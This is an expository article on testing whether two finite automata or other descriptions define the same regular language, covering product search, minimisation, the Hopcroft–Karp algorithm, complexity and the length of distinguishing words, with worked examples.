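# Deciding whether two descriptions define the same regular language, and what this means for learning from finite samples

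## Automata, languages and the equivalence question

A regular language is a set of words that a machine with a fixed, finite amount of memory can recognise. The same regular language can be described in many ways, such as by a diagram of states and arrows, a search pattern or a few lines of code. The equivalence problem is to decide whether two descriptions define the same language. It comes up when a programmer rewrites a pattern to make it faster and wants to be sure that it still matches the same words, or when an engineer compares a specification with the system built from it.

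Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, asked which kinds of input a net of idealised neurons, or any finite automaton, can respond to. In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959), Rabin and Scott limited the machines to yes-or-no output and proved that an algorithm can decide whether two of them are equivalent. They thought most of this was evident from earlier work by Burks and Wang. The equivalence problem has since found a use in learning theory. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, proved that equivalence is decidable for a kind of description exactly when one can calculate, from the size of the target's description, how long the training words must be for a learner to get every longer word right.

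### Words, languages and ways to describe them

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, the letters. A word is a finite sequence of letters, and its length is the number of letters in it. Over the alphabet {a, b}, abba is a word of length 4. The empty word, with no letters at all, has length 0 and counts as a word like any other. (Many texts write "string" for word; Rabin and Scott wrote "tape".)

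A language is any set of words over one alphabet, and it may be finite or infinite. Straubing and Weil (2010), in *An Introduction to Finite Automata and their Connection to Logic*, describe a coffee machine that takes coins of 20, 10 and 5 cents and pours a cup once it has received at least 25 cents. The alphabet is the three coins, and the language is the set of 27 coin sequences that buy a coffee. The set of all words over {a, b} with no two b's in a row is an infinite language.

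Working with an infinite language requires a finite description of it, and the simplest kind is the deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. A DFA has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state and some of which are accepting. A transition table gives exactly one next state for each state and letter. The DFA begins in the start state, reads a word from left to right, and changes state at each letter according to the table. It accepts the word if it finishes in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise.

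*Automata, languages, and grammars* (Moore, 2019) opens with a three-state DFA for the language with no two b's in a row. State 1, the start, means the last letter was not a b. State 2 means the last letter was a single b, and state 3 means two b's in a row have appeared somewhere. States 1 and 2 accept. The word abab takes the machine through states 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, so it is accepted. The word abba takes it through 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, so it is rejected. Once in state 3, the machine stays there, because later letters cannot remove the double b.

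A DFA's only memory is its current state. Rabin and Scott proved that no DFA accepts exactly the words made of some number of 0s, then a 1, then the same number of 0s. The number of leading 0s can exceed any fixed number of states, so a DFA cannot always keep track of it.

Definitions of a DFA differ on whether every state must have a next state for every letter. Straubing and Weil don't require this, and their DFA rejects a word if it reaches a missing transition. All missing transitions can instead lead to one added rejecting state that can't be left, so the two conventions describe the same languages, but their state counts can differ by one.

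A nondeterministic finite automaton, or NFA, may have several next states for the same state and letter, or none. One word can then have many runs, and the NFA accepts it if at least one run ends in an accepting state. Moore's example accepts the words whose third letter from the end is a b. It starts in state 1, which loops on both letters, and on a b it may also move to state 2. Any letter then leads from state 2 to state 3, and from state 3 to state 4, which is the only accepting state and has no moves out. The machine accepts the word abaa because of the run 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, even though another run stays in state 1 throughout. Acceptance depends only on whether an accepting run exists, not on the probability of following it. Rabin and Scott, who introduced NFAs, proved that every NFA has a DFA with the same language, though the DFA is often much larger. A DFA for Moore's example has to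 keep track of the last three letters, so it needs eight states, while the NFA has four.

A regular expression is a formula built from single letters and the empty set using union (written `|`), concatenation, and the star, which stands for any number of repetitions, including none. For example, `(a|b)*ab(a|b)*` describes the words of a's and b's that contain `ab`. Straubing and Weil credit Kleene with the proof that regular expressions and finite automata describe the same languages. A language is regular if it has a description of any one of these kinds, and it then has descriptions of all of them.

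### Two machines that differ late

Over the one-letter alphabet {a}, a word is determined by its length, and two small DFAs are easy to follow by hand. Machine A has states 0, 1, 2 and 3 and starts in state 0. Each a moves it to the next state, or from state 3 back to state 0. Every state accepts except state 3. Machine B is the same except that it goes from state 3 to state 1.

| Word length | State of A | A | State of B | B |
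|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | accepts | 0 | accepts |
| 1 | 1 | accepts | 1 | accepts |
| 2 | 2 | accepts | 2 | accepts |
| 3 | 3 | rejects | 3 | rejects |
| 4 | 0 | accepts | 1 | accepts |
| 5 | 1 | accepts | 2 | accepts |
| 6 | 2 | accepts | 3 | rejects |
| 7 | 3 | rejects | 1 | accepts |

A rejects words of length 3, 7, 11 and so on, in steps of four. B rejects words of length 3, 6, 9 and so on, in steps of three. At lengths 4 and 5 the machines are in different states, but both states are accepting. The shortest distinguishing word, meaning a word that one description accepts and the other rejects, is therefore six a's.

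Machine A is only one description of its language. The same language is defined by a cycle of eight states in which the fourth and the eighth reject, by the regular expression `(aaaa)*(ε|a|aa)`, where ε stands for the empty word, and by a line of code that rejects words whose length leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. These descriptions differ in size and look nothing alike, but they all accept exactly the same words.

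An encoding links each text to its language by a fixed rule that turns the text into a procedure answering yes or no on every word. Chen and colleagues define encodings so that every finite text counts as a description. If the encoding is for DFAs, for example, a text that doesn't describe a valid DFA stands for the empty language. Most languages have no description under any given encoding, because all finite texts can be put in a numbered list but all languages cannot. Moore sets the proof for DFAs as an exercise, and the same argument works for any encoding.

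### Membership, equivalence and decidability

The membership question is whether a given word is in the language that a given description defines. For a DFA, answering it takes one table lookup per letter. It can also be answered for any other encoding, because the definition of an encoding requires this.

The equivalence question is whether two descriptions define the same language, meaning that every word belongs to both languages or to neither. It can be hard even when membership is easy to decide. Context-free grammars, which are sets of rewriting rules that can describe things like correctly nested brackets, have a fast algorithm for membership, but no algorithm can decide whether two of them are equivalent.

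Testing words one by one eventually refutes every false claim of equivalence, but it never confirms a true one. The test runs both descriptions on each word in order of length and stops at the first disagreement. On machines A and B it stops at the seventh word. On machine A and its eight-state version it never stops, and nothing during the run shows whether it will. For example, a DFA that accepts only the word of 1,000 a's and a DFA that accepts nothing agree on the first thousand words and disagree on the next one.

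Rabin and Scott illustrate the difficulty with a story. Someone gives you an automaton without telling you what it does, and it may be an "elaborate practical joke" that rejects everything. If it is, you could keep feeding it tapes without ever knowing when you had tried enough. The solution is to calculate from the two descriptions a number N such that, if they define different languages, they differ on some word of length at most N. Agreement on all words up to that length then proves equivalence. For DFAs, such a bound exists and follows from the numbers of states alone. It has to grow with the machines, since no bound below 1,000 works for the pair with the 1,000 a's.

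A bound N on word length makes the search finite, though possibly still long. Over two letters there are 2^(N+1) − 1 words of length at most N, which is more than two million for N = 20.

A yes-or-no problem is decidable if a single procedure always halts with the right answer, whatever the input. A procedure is anything a computer program could carry out given unlimited time and memory. The same procedure must work for every input because, for any one pair of descriptions, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, which doesn't help someone who doesn't know which. Testing the descriptions on one string after another doesn't meet the requirement to halt, since it never finishes when they define the same language. The definition sets no limit on time or memory, so a decidable problem can still be impractical to solve.

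Whether equivalence is decidable for a set of languages depends on how the languages are encoded as texts. Chen and colleagues therefore define the problem for a particular encoding: given any two texts, determine whether the encoding assigns them the same language.

### The smallest machine for a language

The eight-state version of machine A has four more states than it needs. The Myhill–Nerode theorem gives the minimum number of states for a language without reference to any machine. Two words x and y are interchangeable for a language L if, for every word z, including the empty word, either xz and yz are both in L or neither is. This sorts all words into classes. L is regular exactly when the number of classes is finite, and that number is the smallest number of states of any DFA for L. A DFA that is in the same state after x and after y must accept both xz and yz or reject both, so words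 from different classes must lead to different states. If there are finitely many classes, they can serve as the states of a DFA in which the letter a leads from the class of x to the class of xa. This is the minimal DFA for L, and it is unique up to renaming of states. Myhill's own version, as Rabin and Scott present it, also allows extra letters in front of x and y, which makes finer distinctions and can produce far more classes. Nerode's version adds letters only at the end and yields the smallest machine.

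Machines A and B are both minimal. In each, the smallest number of a's that leads to a rejecting state is 3 from state 0, 2 from state 1, 1 from state 2 and 0 from state 3, so no two states are equivalent and none is superfluous.

### The learning question

A learner may have no description of an unknown language, only a list of words labelled as in or out of it. If the list contains every word up to length N, it is a complete sample up to length N. The complete sample of machine A's language up to length 5 fits machine B equally well, but adding a particular word of length 6 rules B out.

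Many other regular languages also fit the sample. For example, changing whether A's language contains the word of seven a's, or the word of seven hundred a's, gives another regular language that fits. So no finite sample fits exactly one regular language. Chen and colleagues point out that a finite sample cannot single out one language even within a class as simple as the finite languages.

A finite sample can identify the target language if we know a limit on the size of its DFA. Only finitely many DFAs over a given alphabet have at most four states, so some word length is enough to separate all those that define different languages. By Chen and colleagues' bound of 2c − 2 for c states, that length is at most 6. If the target is known to have a DFA with at most four states, a complete sample of words up to length 6 therefore leaves only one possible language. For other kinds of description,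 the question is likewise how long the words in a complete sample must be before only one language within a given size limit fits, and whether that length can be calculated in advance.

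## Comparing two deterministic automata

Two DFAs with at most c states each can be tested for equivalence by running both on every word up to length 2c − 2, but for two 50-state machines over a two-letter alphabet, that means about 6 × 10^29 words. Almost all of these runs are redundant, because if two words lead to the same state in the first machine and to the same state in the second, any letters that follow produce the same outcome after either word. Only one of the two words needs to be tried. Two 50-state machines have only 2,500 pairs of states, so at most 2,500 words need to be tried.

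Three standard methods use this: searching the pairs directly, reducing both machines to their smallest form, and merging states that must be equivalent if the machines are. Below, the two machines have n and m states, and k is the number of letters. A running time of O(knm) means at most some constant times knm.

### Searching the pairs of states

The product machine runs two DFAs side by side. Its states are pairs (p, q), with p from the first DFA and q from the second. It starts in the pair of start states, and each letter takes a pair to the pair of next states. A pair is a conflict if exactly one of its two states accepts.

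1. Put the pair of start states in a queue and mark it as seen.
2. Take the pair at the front of the queue. If it is a conflict, stop: the languages differ.
3. Otherwise, work out the next pair for each letter. Mark every pair not seen before and put it at the back of the queue.
4. Go back to step 2. If the queue is empty, stop: the machines are equivalent.

After reading any word w, the product machine is in the pair of states that the two DFAs reach on w. If w is a distinguishing word, this pair is a conflict, and the search will reach it unless it finds another conflict first. Conversely, each pair in the queue is reached by some word, so every conflict the search finds has a distinguishing word. The search halts because there are at most nm pairs and each enters the queue at most once. It takes O(knm) time and memory for up to nm marks.

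To recover the word, the search stores with each pair the previous pair and the letter that led from it, then traces back from the conflict. The queue handles pairs in order of word length, so the first conflict gives a shortest distinguishing word. On machines A and B from the previous section, the search follows the rows of the table there and stops after six a's at the seventh pair, (A2, B3), where A accepts and B rejects.

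The search creates pairs as it reaches them instead of building the product machine beforehand, and often most of the nm pairs are unreachable.

### Minimising both machines

Because a language has only one minimal DFA, two DFAs are equivalent exactly when minimising them gives the same result. Minimising a DFA means first deleting the states that no word reaches from the start, then combining states that no word can tell apart. Partition refinement finds the states to combine by starting with large blocks of states and splitting them until no further split is necessary.

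Edward Moore published the oldest version in 1956. (He is not the Moore who wrote *Automata, languages, and grammars*.)

1. Put the accepting states in one block and the rejecting states in another.
2. In each round, compare the states within each block. Two states stay together only if, for every letter, their next states were in the same block when the round began.
3. Stop after a round that splits nothing.

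A word separates two states if it is accepted from one and rejected from the other. After round i, two states share a block exactly when no word of length at most i separates them. This is true at the start, when i = 0 and the only word to consider is the empty one. A word of length i + 1 separates two states exactly when its first letter leads them to states that the remaining i letters separate, which round i + 1 checks. If a round changes nothing, the next would make the same comparisons, so the blocks are final. Each round before the last adds at least one block, so there are fewer than n rounds. With a suitable sorting method, each round takes O(kn) time, for a total of O(kn²).

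One can also run the refinement on the states of both machines together. The machines are equivalent exactly when their start states end in the same block. Here is the run for A and B.

| Round | Blocks |
|---|---|
| 0 | {A0, A1, A2, B0, B1, B2}, {A3, B3} |
| 1 | {A0, A1, B0, B1}, {A2, B2}, {A3, B3} |
| 2 | {A0, B0}, {A1, B1}, {A2, B2}, {A3, B3} |
| 3 | {A0, B0}, {A1, B1}, {A2, B2}, {A3}, {B3} |
| 4 | {A0, B0}, {A1, B1}, and four single states |
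| 5 | {A0, B0}, and six single states |
| 6 | eight single states |

A3 and B3 separate in round 3, because A3 leads to A0 and B3 leads to B1. Each later round separates the pair of states one step earlier, until the start states separate in round 6. The shortest distinguishing word therefore has length 6.

If the two machines were minimised separately, the last step is to compare them state by state. The algorithm pairs the two start states. From each pair, it follows every letter in both machines and pairs the states reached. The machines are different if some state would need two partners, or if an accepting state is paired with a rejecting one. Otherwise they are identical except for the names of their states. This takes O(kn) time for n states and an alphabet of k letters.

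Moore's method examines every state in every round, even when only one small block has changed. John Hopcroft's method of 1971 avoids this by working backwards from the blocks. It keeps a list of splitters, each consisting of a block S and a letter a. To use a splitter, it collects all states whose arrow for a leads into S, then splits every block that contains both collected and uncollected states. When a block Y splits into two parts, it updates the list for each letter. If Y paired with that letter is still on the list, it replaces that pair with two new ones, one for each part. Otherwise, it adds only the smaller part, paired with that letter.

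Once Hopcroft's method has dealt with Y for the letter a, the smaller part of Y is enough. At that point, a leads either all or none of the states in each block into Y. Among states that a leads into Y, those that land in one part are exactly those that don't land in the other, so both parts would cause the same splits. The method examines the arrows into a state only when that state's block is a splitter. By the next time this happens for the same letter, the block is at most half as large. It can halve at most log₂ n times, so processing the kn arrows takes O(kn log n) time in total.

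The bound holds for a fixed alphabet. *Re-describing an algorithm by Hopcroft* shows that when the number of letters can also grow, the original version doesn't run in O(kn log n) time, although textbooks often give that figure. A later variant by David Gries does run in that time. Almeida and Zeitoun's *Description and Analysis of a Bottom-Up DFA Minimization Algorithm* gives a linear-time algorithm for DFAs in which states that can reach one another form only simple cycles. Every DFA over one letter is of this kind, including A and B.

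### Merging states: the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm

Minimisation does more than the question requires, because it determines which states are equivalent across the whole automaton. Hopcroft and Richard Karp avoided this in *A Linear Algorithm for Testing Equivalence of Finite Automata* (1971). Their algorithm assumes that the two start states are equivalent and works out what follows. If two states are equivalent, so are their next states under every letter, so the algorithm keeps merging states that must be equivalent until it meets a conflict or has nothing left to merge.

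It records the merges in a union-find structure, which keeps a collection of separate sets. The "find" operation returns the set that contains a given state, and "union" merges two sets.

1. Put each state of both machines in a set of its own. Put the pair of start states in a queue.
2. Take the pair (p, q) at the front of the queue. If p and q are already in the same set, drop the pair and take the next one.
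3. If exactly one of p and q accepts, stop: the languages differ.
4. Otherwise merge the sets of p and q, and for each letter put the pair of next states in the queue.
5. Go back to step 2. If the queue is empty, stop: the machines are equivalent.

On machines A and B the run goes like this.

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. (A0, B0) | merge: {A0, B0} |
| 2. (A1, B1) | merge: {A1, B1} |
| 3. (A2, B2) | merge: {A2, B2} |
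| 4. (A3, B3) | merge: {A3, B3} |
| 5. (A0, B1) | merge: {A0, A1, B0, B1} |
| 6. (A1, B2) | merge: {A0, A1, A2, B0, B1, B2} |
| 7. (A2, B3) | conflict: A2 accepts, B3 rejects |

The algorithm merges six pairs, and the seventh is a conflict. Each pair is reached from the previous one by reading one a, so the distinguishing word is aaaaaa. The fifth merge already puts B0 and B1 in the same set. Those states are not equivalent, because B is minimal, so after that merge the assumption that A and B are equivalent was bound to fail.

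One equivalent pair is a cycle C of four states and a cycle D of six states, over the one letter a. Both accept in their even-numbered states, so each language consists of the words of even length.

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. (C0, D0) | merge: {C0, D0} |
| 2. (C1, D1) | merge: {C1, D1} |
| 3. (C2, D2) | merge: {C2, D2} |
| 4. (C3, D3) | merge: {C3, D3} |
| 5. (C0, D4) | merge: {C0, D0, D4} |
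| 6. (C1, D5) | merge: {C1, D1, D5} |
| 7. (C2, D0) | merge: {C0, C2, D0, D2, D4} |
| 8. (C3, D1) | merge: {C1, C3, D1, D3, D5} |
| 9. (C0, D2) | already in the same set; the queue is empty |

The algorithm returns "equivalent" after eight merges. The search of the product machine continues through (C1, D3), (C2, D4) and (C3, D5) before it comes back to (C0, D0), so it visits 12 pairs.

The proof that dropping those pairs is safe uses an invariant, a statement that remains true each time the algorithm returns to step 2. The invariant is that for every pair (p, q) the algorithm has merged, p and q both accept or both reject, and for every letter their next states are either already in the same set or waiting in the queue as a pair. *Sound up-to techniques and Complete abstract domains* (Bonchi, Giacobazzi and colleagues, 2018) gives it in algebraic form.

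The invariant holds at the start because no pairs have been merged. Suppose it holds when the algorithm takes a pair from the queue. If the algorithm drops the pair, the two states are already in the same set, as the invariant requires for a pair no longer in the queue. If it merges the pair, it has just checked in step 3 that both states accept or both reject, and it adds their next states to the queue in step 4. Earlier merges are unaffected because sets only grow.

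Now suppose the queue is empty. Then for every merged pair and every letter, the next states are in the same set. Any two states r and s in the same set are connected by a chain of merged pairs. Neighbours in the chain agree on acceptance, and their next states on any letter are in the same set, so both properties also hold for r and s. Since the start states are in the same set, it follows by induction on word length that the two machines reach states in the same set after reading any word. Those states agree on acceptance, so the machines accept the same words.

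The algorithm's answer is also right if it stops at a conflict, because every pair in the queue consists of the states that the two machines reach on some word, and at a conflict that word distinguishes the machines.

If the algorithm keeps its pending pairs in a queue, the distinguishing word it finds is a shortest one. Dropping a pair whose states are already merged can't cause it to miss a shorter word, because any word that separates those two states must also separate two neighbours in the chain between them, and those neighbours entered the queue no later than the dropped pair did. With a stack, the word can be longer than necessary. Some versions of the algorithm, including the pseudocode in *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages* (Almeida, Moreira and Reis, 2009), continue from one representative of each merged set instead of the states actually reached. The yes-or-no answer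 is still correct, but the recorded letters may not spell a distinguishing word.

The states of the two machines start in n + m separate sets, and each merge reduces the number of sets by one, so there are at most n + m − 1 merges. Each merge puts k pairs in the queue, and each pair requires two find operations. The 1971 abstract gives the running time as a constant times k times the number of states of the larger machine. This bound is slightly too low, because later analyses by Hopcroft, Jeffrey Ullman and Robert Tarjan showed that the union-find operations take a little more than linear time, as Almeida and colleagues recount in the longer journal version of their paper. The extra factor grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any input that could exist in practice.

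The sets left at the end do not always correspond to the states of the minimal machine. If both machines are four-state cycles in which every state accepts, the algorithm makes four merges and leaves four sets, but the minimal machine has one state. This is because Hopcroft–Karp makes only the merges that follow from the start states being equivalent, while minimisation merges all equivalent states.

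### Which procedure to use

For a single comparison, Hopcroft–Karp is usually the best choice. It needs only a complete transition table, and it is far faster than the product search when the machines are equivalent but their cycles have different lengths. For example, if the machines are one-letter cycles of 1,000 and 1,001 states in which every state accepts, the product search visits 1,001,000 pairs, while Hopcroft–Karp finishes after 2,000 merges.

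The product search is simpler to implement than Hopcroft–Karp, and it can be used for some tests that Hopcroft–Karp can't. For example, it can test whether every word of the first language is also in the second, if a pair counts as a conflict only when the first state accepts and the second rejects. Hopcroft–Karp's merging doesn't work for this test. If every word accepted from p or from q is also accepted from r, that doesn't show how p compares with q, so a chain of such inclusions doesn't show how the states at its ends compare. The product search also runs well on parallel hardware, because the processors only have to share a table of the pairs already seen.

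Minimisation is useful when there are many machines to compare. Sorting 1,000 DFAs into groups with the same language takes 499,500 comparisons if one tests every pair. Instead, one can minimise each machine once and number its states in the order a search from the start state reaches them, taking the letters in a fixed order. Equivalent machines then have identical transition tables, which a program can look up as text. Minimisation is also the right choice when one needs the smaller machine itself or needs to know which states of the original machine are equivalent.

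If the machines differ, the distinguishing word is often more useful than the answer "no". For *Algorithms for testing equivalence of finite automata*, Norton (2009) added an equivalence test to JFLAP, a program in which students draw automata. Instructors can use the test to grade homework, and students can see a word that their automaton wrongly accepts or rejects.

### Measured running times

Almeida and colleagues compared these methods on 10,000 pairs of random DFAs for each combination of machine size and alphabet size. Every DFA had a complete transition table and no unreachable states. They wrote all the programs in Python, ran them on one computer and stopped any that took more than 10 hours. The table gives the total time in seconds that each method took for all 10,000 pairs, excluding the time to set up data structures.

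| Method | 5 states, 50 letters | 50 states, 2 letters | 50 states, 50 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimisation (Hopcroft) | 85.2 | 566.8 | 17,749.7 |
| Minimisation (Brzozowski) | 1,393.6 | over 10 hours | over 10 hours |
| Hopcroft–Karp, checking for conflicts at the end | 25.3 | 23.2 | 317.5 |
| Hopcroft–Karp, stopping at the first conflict | 5.4 | 1.4 | 14.3 |
| Search of the pairs | 51.5 | 1.3 | 29.4 |

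Brzozowski's method reverses all the arrows in an automaton, makes the result deterministic, and then repeats both steps. This yields the minimal DFA but can take exponential time.

The original Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, as Almeida and colleagues describe it, looks for conflicts only after making all its merges. They changed it to check each pair as it comes up, as in the steps above, which made it about 17 times faster for 50 states and two letters. The original processed 98.9 pairs of states on average, close to the maximum of 99, while the version that stopped early processed 2.6. So nearly all the random pairs of automata were inequivalent, and differed on very short words. The experiment is therefore a good guide to how fast each method finds a difference, but it includes almost no cases where a method had to prove equivalence.

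Two other features of the data exaggerate the gaps. For five states and 50 letters, the pair search went through 29.7 pairs on average, although two five-state machines have only 25. The printed pseudocode checks whether a pair has been processed, but not whether it is already waiting, so the same pair can enter the queue more than once. Marking pairs as they enter the queue avoids this and would probably remove part of union-find's advantage in that column. Hopcroft's minimisation also grew much faster than its n log n bound would suggest. In the journal version's timings for two letters, going from 5 to 50 states multiplied its time by 106, whereas n log n growth would give about 24. The Python implementation probably accounts for some of the difference. Hopcroft–Karp is still more than a thousand times faster than minimisation for 50 states and 50 letters, so a better implementation is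 unlikely to reverse its lead on machines like these.

In *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking*, Heemstra, Martens and Wijs (2025) handled much larger machines using graphics processors (GPUs), which run hundreds of thousands of small tasks at once. To check equivalence, they searched the pairs of states using a hash table, because a union-find structure is hard to share among so many tasks. They described the machines by rules, from which the program generated the states during the search.

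An NVIDIA RTX 3090 took 248 seconds to check a machine with 1,073,741,824 states and 62 seconds to check a cyclic machine with 433,494,437 states. A machine with about a million states took 0.3 seconds, most of which went into starting the GPU. Testing whether one language contains the other took 15 seconds for a product of 1.8 billion pairs.

In the equivalence tests, Heemstra and colleagues compared every machine with itself, so that the search could never stop early. They concluded that parallel processing largely makes up for not using union-find. The tests can't support that conclusion, because when a machine is compared with itself, the number of reachable pairs equals the number of states, so union-find would not reduce the number of pairs visited. Comparing cycles of 1,000 and 1,001 states would be a harder test, since the search has to visit 500 times as many pairs as Hopcroft–Karp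 merges. Heemstra and colleagues also gave no CPU timings for these problems, so the speed-up from using a GPU is unknown.

For minimisation, they implemented four algorithms on an older GPU, and the best one depended on the machine:

- A method based on following all paths at once takes very few steps in theory, but it needs about n⁶ parallel tasks. It took 67 seconds on a machine with 89 states and didn't finish within the five-minute limit on one with 144.
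- A parallel version of Moore's method minimised a machine with 67 million states in 1.5 seconds. On a one-letter cycle with 2.2 million states it took 142 seconds, because the blocks split off one state at a time and it needed over two million rounds.
- Precomputing the effect of 2, 4, 8 and more repetitions of each letter cut the time for that cycle to 1.1 seconds. It made the method slower on most of the other machines, and on the largest it ran out of memory.
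- Sorting the states by the blocks they lead to was often fastest on machines derived from communication protocols and industrial systems. On one with 74,958 states it took 0.12 seconds, against 7.2 for the parallel version of Moore's method.

In random machines, a short word separates almost any two states, but in cycles like the one with 2.2 million states, separating two states can take a long word. Timings on random machines are therefore a poor guide to timings on machines with long cycles.

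### How hard the problem is

Deciding whether two DFAs define the same language is NL-complete, meaning that it is in NL and at least as hard as every other problem in NL. NL is the class of yes-or-no problems that a nondeterministic program can solve using memory proportional to the logarithm of the input size, not counting the read-only input. A nondeterministic program can make guesses, and it counts as answering "yes" if some sequence of guesses leads to "yes".

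A nondeterministic program can show that two DFAs are different by guessing a distinguishing word one letter at a time. It stores only the current pair of states and a counter, which lets it stop after nm letters. *Automata theory on sliding windows* (2017) uses this method for a related problem. For two machines with a million states each, the pair and the counter together take about 80 bits. Inequivalence is therefore in NL, and since NL is closed under complement, equivalence is too.

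The problem is NL-hard because it includes the NL-complete problem of deciding whether one point in a directed graph can be reached from another. To build a DFA from the graph, each point becomes a state and each link becomes an arrow with a different letter, while all unused letters lead to a rejecting sink. The starting point becomes the start state, and only the target accepts. The resulting DFA accepts some word exactly when there is a route to the target, so comparing it with a DFA that accepts nothing decides whether the target can be reached. *Decomposing Finite Languages* (2023) shows that testing whether a DFA accepts anything remains NL-complete even when the DFA's language is finite.

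DFA equivalence is tractable even though it is NL-complete. Every problem in NL has a polynomial-time algorithm, and for DFAs the algorithms above are close to linear. A huge number of processors can also solve any NL problem in very few steps. However, no ordinary program can compare DFAs with only logarithmic memory unless every problem in NL has such a program, and nobody knows whether that is the case. *Equivalence of Deterministic One-Counter Automata is NL-complete* (2013) proved that the problem stays NL-complete for DFAs that also have a counter, which can recognise languages that aren't regular.

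The best known running times on a single processor date from the 1970s. In an article updated in 2026, Heemstra and colleagues still name Hopcroft's method as the most efficient for minimisation. Equivalence testing has hardly any room for improvement. Redirecting any one arrow in a minimal DFA changes its language, so an algorithm must read every arrow in two minimal machines to confirm that they are equivalent. Hopcroft–Karp takes little more time than that.

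The parallel minimisation method that needs n⁶ tasks can be improved with fast matrix multiplication. If multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes about N^2.372 operations, the figure that Heemstra and colleagues use, the method needs about n^4.74 processors, which is still some 170 trillion for 1,000 states.

### Common errors

A missing sink state can make a program report that two different machines are equivalent, or that two equivalent machines differ. For example, one machine might have a single accepting state with a loop for a and no arrow for b, so it accepts only words made of a's. Another might have a single accepting state with loops for both letters, so it accepts everything. A program that skips missing arrows follows only the letter a, finds no conflict and reports that the machines are equivalent, although the word b distinguishes them. The opposite error can occur after minimisation,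 because some programs leave out the sink. The DFA for words with no two b's in a row has three states with its sink and two without it. A state-by-state comparison treats these versions as different, although no word distinguishes them. Adding a rejecting sink to every incomplete machine before doing anything else prevents both errors.

A comparison can also go wrong when the two automata have different alphabets. If one uses only a and the other uses a and b, a program that loops over the letters of its first argument never tries b when the automaton that uses only a comes first. A sign of this bug is that swapping the two automata changes the answer. The comparison should use every letter that occurs in either automaton, with missing transitions going to a non-accepting sink state.

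Unreachable states matter only for the state-by-state comparison. If machine A gets a fifth state that rejects, loops to itself and has no arrows coming in from other states, its language stays the same. But refinement can't merge the new state with any other, so the result has five states instead of the minimal four. The product search and Hopcroft–Karp never visit the extra state, so they still give the right answer. If the state-by-state comparison shows a difference but the product search finds no distinguishing word, the first things to check for are leftover unreachable states or a missing sink.

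Copied pseudocode can contain errors too. In the journal version by Almeida and colleagues, the Hopcroft–Karp procedure for nondeterministic automata has its conflict test reversed, so it stops with "different" when the two states agree. Comparing a few machines with themselves is enough to catch this error, because the program will return "different". Whenever a program returns "different", running both machines on the word it gives checks the result directly. A result of "equivalent" has no such short check, but comparing the two machines on all words up to length 10 or so will expose most programming errors.

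## How long a distinguishing word can be

Two inequivalent DFAs with m and n states always differ on some word of length at most m + n − 2. Counting pairs of states gives a much weaker bound. A word of mn or more letters takes the machines through more than mn pairs, so some pair repeats. Removing the letters between the two occurrences leaves a shorter word that ends in the same pair, so a shortest distinguishing word has at most mn − 1 letters. Straubing and Weil get a similar bound, n², for separating two states of one n-state machine. Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues (2011) point out in *Remarks on Separating Words* that the product machine gives only mn − 1, while minimisation gives the best possible bound, m + n − 2. For two 50-state machines, the two bounds are 2,499 and 98.

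### Proof of the bound

In *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, Bordais and Neider (2025) call the m + n − 2 bound a folk theorem. They prove it by running partition refinement on the states of both machines together, where round i separates the pairs of states whose shortest distinguishing word has length i.

1. Refinement starts with two blocks, the accepting states and the rejecting states. Neither is empty, because some word leads one machine to an accepting state and the other to a rejecting state.
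2. Each round either adds at least one block or changes nothing. After a round that changes nothing, no later round changes anything.
3. There are never more blocks than states, so there are at most m + n blocks.

The number of blocks can therefore grow in at most m + n − 2 rounds. Since the machines are inequivalent, some word separates their start states, so these states are in different blocks by the end of round m + n − 2. This means that a word of length at most m + n − 2 distinguishes the machines.

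If two machines with n states each define different languages, some word of length at most 2n − 2 distinguishes them, whatever the size of the alphabet. By the same argument, a word of length at most n − 2 separates any two inequivalent states of a single n-state machine.

The argument gives a slightly stronger bound. If refinement ends with d blocks, the shortest distinguishing word has length at most d − 2. For example, if each machine has a rejecting sink, the two sinks are equivalent and stay in one block, so the bound falls to m + n − 3.

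Programs that leave out sinks need a larger bound. Adding one sink for both machines to share gives m + n + 1 states, so the bound becomes m + n − 1. The two one-state machines in the previous section's missing-sink example reach this bound, since the shortest word that distinguishes them is b, which has length 1.

### Machines that reach the bound

For every n of at least 2, there are two n-state machines whose shortest distinguishing word has length 2n − 2. The first machine cycles through states 0 to n − 1 on the letter a, and only its last state rejects. The second is the same except that its last state leads to state 1 instead of state 0. Machines A and B are the case n = 4.

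After n − 1 letters, both machines are in their last state and reject. The next letter takes the first machine to state 0 and the second to state 1, so from then on the second is one step ahead. Both machines accept until the second reaches its last state again and rejects, after another n − 2 letters, at length 2n − 2. The first machine is then in state n − 2, which accepts.

In the refinement table for A and B, the number of blocks grows from 2 to 8, one block per round. This is the slowest possible growth, and the start states are the last to separate. Any pair of automata that reaches the bound must follow this pattern, so no two of its m + n states can be equivalent.

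The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm also shows why the bound is m + n − 2. Until it finds a conflict, it never puts an accepting and a rejecting state in the same set, so at least two sets remain and it has made at most m + n − 2 merges. It must also make at least one merge for each word length before the conflict, because otherwise its queue would be empty. The conflict therefore occurs at length at most m + n − 2.

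Bordais and Neider give examples over a one-letter alphabet for machines of different sizes, with m ≤ n. The m-state machine accepts only the word of m − 2 letters. The n-state machine is a cycle that accepts this word and then every nth length after it, so the two first differ at length m − 2 + n. This construction needs m ≥ 2. For m = 1, the bound is also reached by a one-state machine that accepts everything and an n-state cycle in which only the last state rejects, since these first differ at length n − 1.

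The cycles in which only the last state rejects also show that Chen and colleagues' bound of 2c − 2 for learning DFAs with c states is tight.

### Finding a shortest distinguishing word

The search of state pairs returns a shortest distinguishing word because it uses a queue to visit the pairs in order of word length. If the program always tries the letters in the same order, repeated runs return the same word, which is the alphabetically first of the shortest words.

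The bound also lets the search stop early. If the search finds no conflict among the pairs reached by words of length up to m + n − 2, the machines are equivalent, even if other pairs remain. For the cycles of 1,000 and 1,001 accepting states in the previous section, this reduces the number of pairs to check from 1,001,000 to 2,000. With more letters, the search often reaches every pair well before that length, so the limit doesn't shorten it.

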